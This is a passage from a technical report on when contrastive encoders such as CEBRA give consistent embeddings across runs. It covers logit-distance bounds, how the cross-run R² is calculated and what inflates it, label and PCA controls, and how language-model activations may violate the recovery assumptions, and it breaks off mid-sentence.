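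In the simulation with permuted clusters, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. It also limits how different the embeddings can be. Suppose the distance is at most $\epsilon$. A log odds is the difference between two log probabilities, so after rescaling it differs between the models by a standard deviation of at most $2\epsilon$. Combining $M$ of them gives

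$$d_{\text{SVD}} \le 2M\epsilon .$$

$d_{\text{SVD}}$ compares the two models' rescaled log odds, which are linear functions of the embeddings plus a shift. It equals 1 minus the average covariance between the two sets of log odds along their best-matching directions. A value of 0 means a rotation or reflection aligns the two sets up to that shift, and 1 means they have no linear relation.

Since $d_{\text{SVD}}$ cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.17 for a three-dimensional embedding and 0.008 for one with 64 dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55, which gives an uninformative bound of 6.2. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions of their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be useful, and they also say that the bound is loose. When they added noise to the embeddings of a two-dimensional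 model, the measured dissimilarity stayed below 0.1 even when the distance rose to 0.25, where the bound is 1. The theorem also needs a stronger form of the diversity condition, which must hold for every selection of $M$ labels from a set that contains all labels but one.

### Comparing scores directly

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They first shift each model's scores so that they add up to zero for every input, which removes the free offset. The squared logit distance $d^2$ is then the sum over labels of the squared difference between the two models' scores, averaged over inputs. It satisfies

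$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's scores in the direction in which they vary least, among the $M$ directions available to them.

The reason is easiest to see with a one-dimensional embedding. Run 2's scores are a linear function of its embedding, so they can serve as a linear prediction of run 1's scores. This prediction has squared error $d^2$, so its $R^2$ is at least $1 - d^2/\mu$. With more dimensions, the whole error could fall in the direction where the scores vary least, so the bound depends on the smallest variance.

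The logit distance is never small when the KL divergence is large, since $d^2$ is at least twice the divergence. In the other direction, if both models give every label a probability of at least $\delta$, with $\delta < 1/3$, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \delta)^2}{\delta} \times \text{KL divergence}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ the factor is about 8,500, so a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that $d^2$ is below 8.5. A better proof would not improve this bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\delta$ is tight up to logarithmic factors. In the example with four labels, $d^2$ equals $2\rho^2$ and rises from 18 to 200 as the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005.

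Distillation experiments, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output, tested the practical consequences. Some students were trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimise the squared logit distance.

| Data | Embedding coordinates | Student's objective | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | 2 | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
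| Synthetic, 7 classes | 2 | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 50 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 50 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | 10 | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | 10 | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

The bird images also had labels for attributes such as crest colour. A linear readout identified the attribute 92% of the time from the teacher's embedding, 72% from the embeddings of students trained on logit distance, and 6% from those of students trained on KL divergence. Guessing would be right 3% of the time. Exactly optimal runs support the same linear readouts, but two models can agree closely on the main task and still differ greatly in what else a linear readout can extract.

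These results do not fully isolate the effect of the objective. On the synthetic data and the bird images, the students trained on logit distance also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may come from better optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues also note that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on KL divergence, but the architecture or early training may still lead runs to similar embeddings.

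### Encoders with outputs of length one

The construction needs scores that grow without limit. If an InfoNCE encoder has unit-length outputs and a fixed temperature $\tau$, every score lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, so $1/\tau$ takes the place of $\rho$ and cannot grow during training. A network also computes the embedding of each sample, whereas each label has a freely adjustable vector, so similar samples tend to have similar embeddings.

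In an appendix, Nielsen and colleagues show that limiting the lengths of the vectors keeps every probability above a positive minimum. For a unit-length encoder that picks the positive from $k$ candidates, this minimum is $e^{-2/\tau}/k$. With 513 candidates and a temperature of 1, it is about 0.00026, which makes the factor in their bound about a million. With a factor that large, the theorem guarantees very little, though it technically applies to a fixed set of candidates.

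We can get a more useful bound for InfoNCE with unlimited negatives by working with the loss directly. Assume that the encoder can represent the optimal scores $\psi^*$. The second derivative of the loss is a variance, so the excess loss at a reference $x$ equals half the variance of $\psi - \psi^*$ under some distribution between the true one and the one the run implies. Because the scores are bounded, the density of that distribution is at least $e^{-2/\tau}$ times the density $q$ of the negatives. This gives

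$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim q}\big[\psi(x,y) - \psi^*(x,y)\big] \le 2\,e^{2/\tau} \times \text{excess loss at } x .$$

The number of candidates no longer appears. If two runs each exceed the minimum loss by at most $\epsilon$ on average, the variance of the difference between their scores averages at most $8 e^{2/\tau}\epsilon$. Suppose also that the embeddings of the run to be predicted are spread evenly over an ordinary sphere. Turning scores into embeddings, as in the argument for logit distance, then gives a bound on the cross-run $R^2$:

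$$R^2 \ge 1 - 24\,\tau^2 e^{2/\tau}\,\epsilon .$$

The table shows how small the excess loss must be to guarantee an $R^2$ of 0.9. For comparison, it also gives the most that training can lower the loss below that of a collapsed embedding, if positives follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution with $\kappa = 1/\tau$.

| Temperature | Total possible reduction in loss (nats) | Excess loss that guarantees $R^2 \ge 0.9$ (nats) |
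|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.0006 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0000000009 |

At a temperature of 1, a run is close enough to the optimum if it achieves 99.7% of the possible reduction in loss. At 0.1, the requirement is far too strict for anyone to check, because the scores of distant samples hardly affect the loss.

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can do much better. In the full-support simulations of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, runs trained for 5,000 steps at temperature 0.3 with batches of 2,000 recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, so they must also nearly match each other. One likely reason is that the latent variables filled the sphere without gaps. Each neighbourhood overlaps the next, so getting nearby distances right also constrains the overall shape.

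### Separate clusters

A fixed temperature does not give this protection when positives must share a discrete label. Suppose there are six equally common labels and the encoder places them at the six ends of three perpendicular axes in a three-dimensional embedding. The loss is symmetric in the labels, so it does not depend on which labels sit at opposite ends of an axis. If a second run swaps two labels from different axes, its loss is the same at every temperature, but the best linear map between the two runs has an $R^2$ of 2/3. The bound above does not apply because the encoder cannot attain the optimal scores for pairs with different labels.

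More coordinates can remove this ambiguity. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) analyses a supervised loss derived from InfoNCE. It proves that near-optimal embeddings have tight classes whose means lie close to the corners of a regular simplex, which are all equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Any permutation of these corners is a rotation or reflection, so swapping labels does not reduce linear agreement. Unlike the exact theorems, this result covers near-optimal embeddings, but it concerns class means. A simplex with $k$ corners needs $k-1$ coordinates, so a three-dimensional embedding has room for four labels but not six.

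### Finite recordings

These bounds all apply to the expected loss over the data distribution. An encoder trained on a finite recording can lower its training loss by fitting accidental features of that recording, so a low training loss does not ensure a low expected loss. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) notes that theory on how contrastive learning generalises has largely focused on later classification tasks, and instead studies how well a trained encoder finds similar items among unseen data, compared with an ideal search. Two encoders can perform well on either task even if no linear map relates their embeddings. Nelson and colleagues report that Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) proved, for nonlinear ICA, that the latent variables can be nearly recovered when the mixing function nearly preserves distances on average. That result relaxes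 an assumption about how the data arose, but does not specify how long to train or how much data to record.

In CEBRA's time-only mode, the minimum loss is unknown, so researchers cannot measure the excess loss. Two runs with the same held-out loss may then be equally far from the optimum in different directions.

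## How the cross-run R² is calculated and what moves it

Two runs with equal losses may have learned different embeddings, so researchers compare the embeddings directly. CEBRA's consistency score does this with an ordinary linear regression. The score depends on how similar the runs are, but also on which run is the target, how many coordinates and independent data points there are, and whether the researcher averages the embeddings over labels first.

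### One regression for each ordered pair

Let $z_i$ and $z'_i$ be the embeddings that two runs give to data point $i$. To score the first run as a predictor of the second, we find the matrix $A$ and the shift $b$ that minimise the squared error, and report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert z'_i - A z_i - b \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z'_i - \bar z' \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar z'$ is the second run's mean embedding. Schneider and colleagues include the shift, so their score tests for an affine relation, although they call it linear consistency. They then swap the roles of the two runs. With $n$ runs this makes $n^2 - n$ scores, or 90 for the ten runs they used.

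The CEBRA user guide describes two modes for comparing embeddings. The mode for comparing runs assumes that row $i$ of one embedding corresponds to row $i$ of the other, as it does when both runs use the same recording or when the embeddings come from two brain regions recorded at the same time. The mode for comparing datasets first matches the embeddings by label.

CEBRA's reference page for the scoring function lists an argument for a list of embeddings but none for held-out data. This implies that the function scores each regression on the points used to fit it. Such an $R^2$ cannot fall below 0, because the regression can always predict the mean, and it can be well above 0 even for unrelated embeddings.

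The formula above pools the squared errors of all coordinates. Another common method, the default in scikit-learn, is to calculate $R^2$ for each coordinate and average the results. Suppose a run's first coordinate has variance 9 and its second has variance 1, and another run predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The pooled score is 0.9 and the average is 0.5. Comparisons between studies therefore need to state which version each study used. The examples below use the pooled version unless otherwise noted.

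### Why the two directions can differ

Owenxz, a CEBRA user, asked on GitHub why the same pair of animals had two very different scores. According to the reply, regressing the first embedding on the second is a different problem from regressing the second on the first, and users who do not care about the difference can average the two scores.

Regressing in the two directions can give different scores. Suppose one run's embedding is $(s, n)$, where $s$ and $n$ are independent and have equal variance, and the other run has kept only $s$. Predicting $s$ from $(s, n)$ gives an $R^2$ of 1. Predicting $(s, n)$ from $s$ recovers $s$ perfectly and $n$ not at all, so $R^2$ is 0.5. Both scores would be the same if the second run output two redundant coordinates, such as $(s, 2s)$. Reporting only the average, 0.75, would hide that the second run has lost a variable. If an invertible affine map relates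 the runs, $R^2$ is 1 in both directions, so a large gap between the scores is a reason to check whether one run has partly collapsed.

The gap between the $R^2$ values in the two directions can also reveal a difference in shape. Let the first run be a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the second a flattened figure of eight, $(\cos\theta, 0.3\sin 2\theta)$, with $\theta$ spread evenly. A linear fit from the circle to the figure of eight has an $R^2$ of 0.92, because the coordinate it misses has little variance. The reverse fit has an $R^2$ of 0.50. A researcher who looked only at the first value could wrongly conclude that the two runs had learned the same shape.

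### Averages over many runs

Ten runs give 90 scores but only ten independent trainings, so a significance test should not treat the scores as 90 separate observations. If nine runs agree perfectly and the tenth is unrelated to them, 18 of the 90 scores are near 0 and the average is 0.8. The average would also be 0.8 if every pair scored 0.8. In the first case the researcher can discard or retrain one run, but in the second the details of every run are unreliable. If the runs instead fall into two groups of five, with perfect agreement inside each group and an $R^2$ of 0.5 between them, the average is 0.72. The full matrix of scores distinguishes these cases.

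iTuna, a Python package that Tobias Schmidt and Steffen Schneider released in 2026, automates the whole procedure. It trains several copies of a model from different seeds, aligns their embeddings and reports how well they match. Its developers compare it to a unit test, the kind of small automatic check that programmers run on their code. The user chooses the class of maps for the alignment: none, reordering and sign flips, linear maps or affine maps.

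The demonstration notebook for iTuna applies it to CEBRA and the rat hippocampus data. It trains five time-only models on the first 80% of the recording, then scores their consistency on that part and on the remaining 20%. The notebook recommends checking both scores and gives the rule of thumb that a score above 0.9 generally indicates reliable, reproducible embeddings.

The notebook turns on an option called "include_diagonal", which, judging by its name, also compares each run with itself. These self-comparisons always score 1, so including them would raise the average R². Five runs give 20 comparisons between different runs and five self-comparisons, so a true average of $r$ would be reported as $0.8r + 0.2$. A reported 0.9 would then correspond to a true average of 0.875, and a reported 0.6 to 0.5.

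The notebook trains for 500 steps, while CEBRA's user guide recommends at least 10,000. Short training is reasonable for a demonstration, but a high score after it would not show that the runs are near the optimum. The notebook also shows how to search for the temperature and number of coordinates that give the highest consistency. Such a search can favour settings under which all runs learn the same simple feature and omit the rest, so it needs the loss as a second criterion.

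### Matching different datasets by label

Recordings from two animals have different neurons and time points, so the rows of their embeddings have no natural pairing. According to CEBRA's *Helper functions* page, the software creates one by sorting continuous labels into a common set of bins, 100 by default, and reducing each embedding to one value per bin. The regression then runs over bins.

Schneider and colleagues used 100 position bins for each running direction. They averaged the unit-length embeddings in each bin and rescaled the average to unit length. They filled empty bins from the two neighbouring ones. The mice all watched the same video, so the researchers could pair their time points directly.

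Averaging within bins reduces variation that does not depend on the label. Suppose one coordinate is $\ell + a$ in the first animal and $\ell + b$ in the second, where $\ell$ depends only on position, $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to it and to each other, and all three have a variance of 1. If we pair single moments at which the two animals were in the same place, $R^2$ is 0.25. If we first average 100 independent moments per bin, the variances of $a$ and $b$ shrink to 0.01 and $R^2$ rises to 0.98. The higher value describes the average map of the track, so a researcher interested in what the activity does from moment to moment needs the lower one.

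### The rat hippocampus benchmark

The best-known consistency figures for CEBRA come from this label-matched comparison, not from repeated runs on one recording. Schneider and colleagues used recordings from four rats, with 48 to 120 neurons each. They computed $R^2$ for all 12 ordered pairs of rats and averaged over ten runs.

The competing methods included t-SNE, UMAP, autoLFADS (which models how neural activity evolves over time) and conv-pi-VAE (Schneider and colleagues' own extension of pi-VAE to inputs of ten time bins). The p-values come from their supplementary table. This report also uses them to match the seven printed averages to the methods, since a larger gap between two averages has a smaller p-value.

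| Method | Average $R^2$ between rats | p-value for the difference from CEBRA with time only |
|---|---|---|
| CEBRA with labels | 94.3% | 0.011 |
| CEBRA with time only | 77.1% | – |
| conv-pi-VAE with labels | 74.7% | 0.999 |
| t-SNE | 67.9% | 0.48 |
| autoLFADS | 64.2% | 0.11 |
| conv-pi-VAE without labels | 53.1% | 0.0001 |
| UMAP | 41.1% | Below 0.0001 |

CEBRA trained with labels scored significantly higher than every other method. CEBRA trained with time only did not differ significantly from t-SNE, autoLFADS or conv-pi-VAE with labels, so the data support a clear advantage only when CEBRA is trained with labels.

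The choice of settings also affects the score. Schneider and colleagues chose CEBRA's parameters by optimising average consistency across the rats. They tuned conv-pi-VAE for consistency between animals, and UMAP and t-SNE for consistency between runs. For autoLFADS they followed its own tuning procedure, which maximises the likelihood of the data. This puts autoLFADS at a disadvantage when the methods are compared on consistency. For the other methods, the best score in a search tends to overstate what the same settings would achieve on new animals. They tried 100 combinations for UMAP. If all 100 were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best would still score about 7.5 points above the average. Choosing the settings on some animals and reporting the score on others would avoid this overstatement.

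Starting runs from the same place can also raise the score. They started t-SNE from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the data, instead of from random positions, because this makes its runs more consistent. Runs that start from the same place can end in the same place even if the objective has many different optima, so high consistency between them is weak evidence of identifiability.

Finally, the CEBRA embeddings had three coordinates and the other embeddings had two. Schneider and colleagues justify this by noting that length-one embeddings with three coordinates lie on a two-dimensional surface, which makes the spaces equal in dimension. But the regression still has three predictors for CEBRA and two for the others. With 200 bins, the extra predictor alone adds little to R².

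### A nonlinear difference with an R² of 0.94

An average of 94% sounds like near-identity. To see how much distortion it allows, suppose that one run places the data on a ring at angle $\theta$, spread evenly, and a second run places them at

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.5 \sin\theta .$$

The best affine map from the first ring to the second has an $R^2$ of 0.94, and so does the best affine map back, even though the relation is not linear. Points move by up to 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, which corresponds to about 25 centimetres of running if the ring represents a round trip on the 1.6-metre track. The second run stretches one side of the ring by a factor of 1.5 and squeezes the opposite side to half its length, so two sections of track that look equally long in one embedding can differ threefold in the other.

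The score stays high because most points are in the same part of both rings (left, right, top or bottom), and these broad differences in position account for most of the variance. An $R^2$ of 0.9 still leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the target's standard deviation. That is accurate enough to show that both runs produced a loop with the positions in order, but not to compare distances along it.

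A topology check can complement the score. Schneider and colleagues used persistent cohomology, which places a growing ball around every point and records which loops and hollows last longest as the balls merge. CEBRA embeddings with 3, 8 and 16 coordinates all had one connected piece and one lasting loop, as expected for a round trip on a track. With shuffled labels, the points covered the sphere, which has a hollow and no loop. This check would distinguish a circle from a figure of eight, which has two loops, but it would not detect the uneven stretching of the ring.

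### Clusters can force agreement

An affine map can send $K$ points to any other $K$ points if the first set does not lie in a flat space of fewer than $K-1$ dimensions, which requires at least $K-1$ coordinates. Wang and Palmer's image networks, with their ten collapsed classes, are an example.

An embedding that consists of $K$ tight clusters behaves like $K$ points, however many data points each cluster contains. If the clusters are in general position and there are enough coordinates, the cross-run $R^2$ is close to 1 for any arrangement of the clusters in the other run. CEBRA's default embedding has eight coordinates, which is enough for nine clusters.

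With fewer than $K-1$ coordinates for $K$ clusters, a score of 1 is no longer guaranteed, but chance still raises the score. If the clusters are equally common and the second run assigns its cluster positions to the labels at random, the expected score is $d/(K-1)$ for $d$ coordinates. For ten clusters, this is 0.33 with three coordinates, 0.89 with eight and 1 with nine. The CEBRA guide recommends increasing the number of hidden units and output coordinates when runs disagree. If the score then rises, the larger encoder may have come closer to the optimum, or the regression may have gained enough predictors to match any arrangement of the clusters.

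To test whether two runs share any structure beyond the cluster centres, we can subtract each embedding's cluster mean and repeat the regression on the residuals. If R² then falls from 0.99 to 0.05, the runs group the same data points together but do not share the arrangement of points within each cluster.

### Few independent samples

The formula for clusters is a case of a more general one. If two embeddings are unrelated and the target has $n$ independent data points, the expected in-sample score is

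$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{d}{n-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates of the source. After we subtract its mean, a target coordinate is a vector with $n-1$ free directions. The regression can match the part of this vector that lies in the $d$ directions spanned by the source's coordinates. For a random vector, this part contains on average $d/(n-1)$ of the squared length.

CEBRA's example code can illustrate the formula. It scores two arrays of random numbers with 1,000 rows each, one with five columns and the other with eight. Comparing them as two runs should give an R² of about 0.5% in one direction and 0.8% in the other. Comparing them as two datasets, with random labels sorted into 100 bins, should give about 5% and 8%. The scores are higher, even though the data are still random, because binning leaves only 100 points for the regression.

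In a time series, $n$ is the number of independent samples, which can be far smaller than the number of rows. CEBRA's usual encoder takes ten time bins as input, so two successive embeddings share nine of them, and the underlying activity also changes slowly. A 250-second recording in 25-millisecond bins has 10,000 rows, but if the embedding takes about five seconds to become unrelated to its earlier values, there are only about 50 independent samples. With 32 coordinates, the expected score for unrelated embeddings is then 32/49, or 0.65, whereas using the number of rows as $n$ would give 0.003.

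Schneider and colleagues calculated consistency for embeddings of mouse brain activity recorded during a 30-second video, which has 900 frames. The embeddings had up to 128 coordinates. With 128 coordinates, chance would contribute 128/899, or about 0.14, to R² if the embedding depended only on the frame and every frame counted as independent. Successive frames resemble each other, so the true baseline is higher. Differences between conditions with the same number of coordinates are less affected, because the conditions share much of this baseline.

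The usual correction, adjusted $R^2$, multiplies the unexplained share by $(n-1)/(n-d-1)$. It turns the 0.65 in the example into 0, and a score of 0.90 into 0.71. But it requires the number of independent samples, which is hard to estimate. A more direct approach is to shift one embedding in time by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, then recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Shifting preserves each embedding's slow fluctuations but destroys the pairing between the two, so the resulting scores show what chance can produce. This control fails if the behaviour is strictly periodic, because some shifts line up the cycles again.

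### Agreement that comes from shared labels

When the assumptions of Proposition 7 hold, the optimal embedding in CEBRA's hypothesis-driven mode is an affine function of the label alone. The embeddings from any two successful runs will then agree, even if the runs use data from two animals whose brains encode position in quite different ways, as long as the encoder can recover position from each animal's activity. For example, one animal's neurons might each respond to one place and another's to distance from the start, but the two embeddings would still share the same geometry because it comes from the labels.

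The benchmark is consistent with a large effect of this kind. Adding labels raised the average score between rats from 77.1% to 94.3% for CEBRA and from 53.1% to 74.7% for conv-pi-VAE. Some of this gain may be real, because labels may also help an encoder separate signal from noise. The time-only score also depends partly on labels, because matching the rats still involved averaging over position bins.

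Schneider and colleagues found that training jointly on several animals made embeddings more consistent between animals, both for the rats (p = 0.024) and for the mice (p = 0.00006). To keep the comparison fair, they evaluated single and joint training at the same decoding performance, for example when the position error for the first rat had fallen below 7 centimetres. However, joint training draws positives for one animal from another animal's data with matching labels, so it directly rewards agreement between animals. A higher score therefore shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the animals had similar codes to begin with.

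The standard control is to shuffle the labels before training. Shuffling raised the median error in decoding a rat's position from 5.8 to 44.7 centimetres, and the loss stayed considerably higher than with the real labels. In the mouse experiments, where the labels were features that a vision model had extracted from each video frame, shuffling also led to poor decoding. These results show that CEBRA doesn't produce a convincing map from just any labels, but the real labels could still have given the embedding its shape.

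The shuffled control has a weakness when the outcome is consistency between runs. If all runs train on the same shuffled labels, a large encoder may memorise them, and the runs can then agree on the training data, though this agreement should disappear on held-out data. Using a different shuffle for each run removes the common target, but it also makes the control easier for the real runs to beat, because they did have a common target.

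Two other controls test the labels' contribution more directly. The first is to train an encoder on the behaviour alone, as Schneider and colleagues did with the rat's position for a different purpose. If the neural embeddings match this label-only embedding as well as they match each other, their agreement may reflect only the labels. The second is to subtract each run's average embedding for each position and direction, then compute R² on the remainders, as with the clusters. This works for runs on the same recording, because each time point in one run has a counterpart in the other. It doesn't work when runs are compared by their bin averages, because the subtraction would leave nothing to compare.

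Comparing scores under identical labels can also help. Schneider and colleagues trained models on different visual areas of the mouse brain, all with the same video as the label. Each model used a separate set of neurons, so shared neurons could not inflate the score. Models of the primary visual cortex agreed more with each other than with models of other areas (p = 0.0002), a difference that the shared labels alone cannot explain. But the video was also easiest to decode from the primary visual cortex, so part of the difference could come from noisier embeddings of the other areas rather than from a different geometry.

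### Held-out data and a PCA baseline

Researchers can hold out test data from only the regression that maps one embedding to the other, or from encoder training as well. In the first case, they fit the map on one part of the data and score it on another, which removes the advantage of extra coordinates. For unrelated embeddings with 32 coordinates and 50 independent samples, the expected score falls from 0.65 to about −2, because the regression has fitted noise and its predictions are worse than the mean. In the second case, they also train the encoders without the test data, which tests whether the runs agree on anything beyond the recording they were trained on.

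iTuna's validation score is of the second kind. To cover the first as well, the map must stay fixed when the score moves from training to validation data. If the software fitted a new map to the validation data, chance would contribute more than before, because the validation part is four times smaller. With three coordinates and a long recording the difference is slight. With 32 it may not be.

The split should follow time, as it does in iTuna's notebook. Assigning individual time bins at random would give nearly every test point a close neighbour in the training part, so the held-out score would be almost the same as the in-sample one. A short gap between the two parts prevents their input windows from overlapping. However, the animal may behave differently at the end of a session, so a low validation score from a time-based split can reflect new conditions rather than unstable training.

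PCA is a useful baseline because it has no random seed, so two runs on the same recording are identical and have a cross-run $R^2$ of exactly 1. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't make a method better than PCA. The method needs some other advantage, such as better decoding. Schneider and colleagues included PCA in their decoding comparison, where CEBRA using only time information did significantly better, but not in their consistency comparison. *Benchmarking Latent Variable Models for Neural Representations* (García Ortiz, 2026) uses PCA, UMAP and t-SNE as baselines for CEBRA and another deep learning method on recordings from navigation and proprioception, the sense of body position.

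PCA can also show where agreement between encoders comes from. Suppose that two CEBRA runs predict each other with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and that the first three principal components of the data predict each run with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Most of what the runs share is then a linear summary of the data, which a researcher could have had without training anything. An encoder with random weights is a similar baseline. If the data lie close to a plane and the untrained network is nearly linear over their range, two untrained encoders can already predict each other well. The score before the first training step shows how much of the final agreement training could have added. (Leaving the base network untrained is a separate control, which tests where the structure in the activations comes from.)

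### CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes

Other similarity measures differ mainly in which differences between two embeddings they ignore. CCA, which Roeder and colleagues used, gives equal weight to every pair of matched directions. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the total variance, and then applies CCA. Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation or reflection, a shift and one overall change of scale. Like the regression, it can report the share of variance explained.

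Four pairs of embeddings show the consequences. The first pair is a circle and an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The second is the ring and its unevenly stretched version. In the third, both runs share a coordinate $s$, but each has a second coordinate that is unrelated to the other run's and has 1% of the variance of $s$. The fourth is the circle and the flattened figure of eight.

| Measure | Differences that do not lower it | Circle and ellipse | Uneven ring | Small unrelated coordinate | Circle and figure of eight |
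|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression $R^2$ | Invertible affine maps | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.50 |
| Mean CCA correlation | Invertible affine maps | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean SVCCA correlation | Affine maps between the directions it keeps | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | Rotations, reflections, shifts and overall scale | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

CCA and the regression are insensitive to the same maps, but their scores can still differ widely, as they do in the third pair. CCA gives the small coordinate half the weight, which is appropriate if the coordinate carries a weak but real signal and misleading if it is noise. Correlations are also on a different scale from $R^2$, so if every canonical correlation is 0.9, the regression's $R^2$ is 0.81.

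Researchers can use the theory to choose a score. The regression and CCA suit models with separate encoders for references and samples. With CEBRA's usual encoder, optimal runs at the same temperature differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a Procrustes score, preferably without the change of scale, is the stricter test. The iTuna page does not list rotations among its map classes, and the affine option it recommends for CEBRA would also match an ellipse to a circle. Researchers who have already fitted the regression can instead check whether its matrix stretches some directions more than others.

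## Where activation data may break the assumptions

Researchers can calculate a cross-run $R^2$ for any data, but the theorems explain a high score only if their assumptions hold. In a language model, a data point is usually a token's hidden state, the numbers that one layer computes for a word or part of a word. Nobody has observed the latent variables behind a hidden state, so most of the assumptions are hard to check directly. Measurements of activations can still show where the assumptions are likely to fail.

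### Uneven distributions and outliers

The standard recovery theorems require latent variables with a uniform marginal distribution, but agreement between runs does not. Word frequencies in text are far from uniform. By Zipf's law, the most common word is roughly 1,000 times as frequent as the 1,000th. In running text, common words are common among both positives and negatives, and the imbalance cancels from the density ratio to the extent that the two share it. If the imbalance affected only the negatives, the optimal scores of the two words would shift relative to each other by $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. An encoder with outputs of length one and a temperature of 1 could not represent that shift, because its scores lie between −1 and 1.

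González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, correct for an uneven marginal by estimating how crowded each region of the embedding is and reweighting the negatives. The correction substantially improved recovery in a simulation whose latent variables were concentrated around one point. It made little difference for simulated time series, so they suggest leaving it out when the data are roughly uniform.

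Activations also contain extreme values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found "massive activations" in 20 of 24 open models. These are values larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same hidden state. In one hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest value was 13,248 and the median was 5. The maximum in Gemma3-27B-it was about 700,000, while the maximums in some Qwen3.5 models were in the hundreds.

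Massive activations occur mainly at a single token position, usually the start of the text, and change little between inputs, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B that token's whole hidden state stays nearly the same across inputs and across later layers. An encoder trained on all tokens therefore receives a tight cluster of points far from the rest.

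The cluster can hide other information. Suppose one token in every 200 has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate, and the other tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The coordinate's overall standard deviation is then about 705. Rescaling it to 1 shrinks the other tokens' standard deviation to 0.007. Very large activations can also dominate the principal components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with such activations, whereas it took hundreds in models whose activations grew gradually.

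Activations can form a stretched cloud without violating the uniformity assumption, because the mixing function may have stretched latent variables that are uniform. The practical problem is that the encoder has to find small signals next to huge ones. Researchers can drop the outlier tokens, limit how often frequent tokens appear, and check whether the embedding changes.

### Information that a layer loses

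Recovery also requires an injective mixing function, so that different latent values never give the same activations. Two runs can agree even when this condition fails, since both can be missing the same information.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers standard decoder-only transformers with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length. The set of weights for which two given prompts collide, meaning they give the same hidden state, has zero volume, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely never lands in it. Billions of comparisons in six models turned up no collisions, although rounding the numbers to low precision can create them.

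If the last hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines every property that is a function of the prompt, such as its topic. But the recovery theorems require the hidden state to be a smooth function of the latent variables, and one that an encoder can learn to invert. Determining the prompt doesn't guarantee this. There are finitely many prompts, and almost any projection of finitely many points onto a line keeps them distinct, even though neighbours on the line may have nothing in common.

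Processing a layer's activations can also destroy information. Some researchers average the hidden states over all tokens of a prompt. The input layer of a model like GPT-2 adds a vector for each token to a vector for each position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average there if both sentences split into the same tokens. Averaging over locations in a vision model can also discard where an object was.

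A layer may also represent more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one with about 131,000 features for a 4,096-dimensional layer of Llama3-8B. A linear map from 131,000 freely varying features to 4,096 dimensions cannot be injective.

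The map from feature values to activations can be injective if only a few features are active at once. For example, if three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, activating all three equally gives the zero vector, the same as activating none. If at most one is ever active, different feature values always give different activation vectors. But the possible latent values then lie on three rays, which do not fill the open region that the flat-space recovery theorems require. Researchers also choose the size of an autoencoder, so its size does not show how many latent variables exist.

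Researchers can test whether a layer has kept a particular variable by training a flexible decoder and evaluating it on held-out text. Success shows that the information is there, but failure may only mean that the decoder is too weak.

An encoder can recover latent variables from several time steps even when one step is not enough. González Laiz and colleagues simulated six latent variables that evolved linearly, but the encoder saw only a one-dimensional signal derived from them. The $R^2$ with the true latent variables was 16% when the encoder saw one time step, 66% with six and 99% with 100. The encoder recovered the latent variables only when the model also learned how they change over time. Giving an encoder several consecutive tokens might help in the same way.

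### The number of latent variables

Most recovery theorems assume that the embedding has the right number of coordinates. This number also affects agreement between runs, because an extra coordinate can leave a direction free to vary from one run to the next.

Intrinsic dimension is the closest measurable quantity. It is the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and estimators infer it from distances between neighbours. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an average of log ratios:

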